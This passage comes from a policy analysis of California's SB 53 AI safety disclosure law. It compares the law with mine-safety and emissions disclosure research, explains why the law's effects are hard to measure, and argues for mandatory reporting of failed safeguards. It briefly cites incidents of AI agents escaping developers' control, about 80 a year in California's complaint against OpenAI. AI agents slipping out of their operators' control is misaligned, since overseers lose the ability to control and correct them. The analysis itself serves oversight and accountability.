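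The Carnegie Endowment's study of the law, published in November 2026, is a guide to putting the law into practice and does not evaluate its effects. Ziosi and her co-authors treat several basic matters as still undecided, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from routine ones. They conclude that California needs stronger outside assessment and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, which makes their judgement well informed but is also a reason to want a separate evaluation.

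No public evidence appears to link SB 53 to changes in developers' conduct, such as a delayed release, an extra safeguard or a test that a developer would otherwise have skipped. California has announced no fine under the law. Such changes may have occurred but would be hard to detect. A manager who reconsiders a decision because someone will have to write it down leaves little trace, and the company has no particular reason to tell anyone.

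The law's effect would be hard to isolate even with better records, because developers also faced the EU's Code of Practice, several government investigations and a great deal of public anger in the same year. Comparing states would not help. Crowell & Moring point out that the laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in the state. A developer cannot easily take more care with a model in California than with the same model in Texas.

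### Why results from mines may not carry over to AI

The mine study's treated group had 151 companies, many with several mines. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. Brookings states that no model had reached the law's computing threshold, whereas Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that a handful had.

There are too few companies to measure the law's effect on rare disasters directly. Suppose eight developers each have a 10% chance of a serious incident in any year, and the law reduces that risk by 13%, the same as the fall in mine injuries. The expected number of incidents would drop from 0.8 a year to about 0.7. A researcher would need roughly 1,000 years of data from before the law and another 1,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

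Smaller events are much easier to study. Suppose each of the eight developers lost control of agents 80 times a year, roughly the total in California's complaint against OpenAI. If the events were independent, less than a year and a half of data from before the mandate, and as much from after it, would be enough to detect the same 13% fall. Researchers would also need to know how much testing each company did, just as Christensen and colleagues divided citations by hours of inspection. Otherwise a company that tested twice as much would look twice as dangerous. The ease of studying smaller events is another reason to make developers report failed safeguards even when nobody is hurt.

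A fall in small incidents might not mean a fall in large ones. Most mine injuries happen one at a time, so a 13% reduction spares many people. In AI, a single decision by the least careful developer could account for most of the expected harm, and improvements at the other developers would not make up for it. The Gujarat audit experiment is somewhat encouraging because the worst polluters made the largest cuts, but they knew the regulator could close them down.

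AI also changes faster than mining. Researchers can compare mines in 2009 and 2011 on the assumption that the work was much the same, but an AI model from two years ago is a different product with different dangers. If incidents doubled after a disclosure law, the law might have failed, developers might have detected more of the incidents that were already happening, or agents might have become more capable and more widely used. The group of companies under the law may also change, since Crowell & Moring cite a projection that the number of models above the computing threshold will reach about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

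The biggest obstacle is probably the lack of an agreed measure of safety. Facilities could learn from one another's carbon dioxide figures because a tonne is the same at every plant. AI developers choose their own tests and set their own limits, so comparison can lower standards rather than raise them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may point to competitors with weaker governance to justify their own. Several of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, so standards could fall across the industry even if every company kept to its framework.

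Mining companies also had no say in what their safety records contained, whereas AI developers assess themselves under SB 53. Government inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year and wrote the citations, which the companies only had to repeat.
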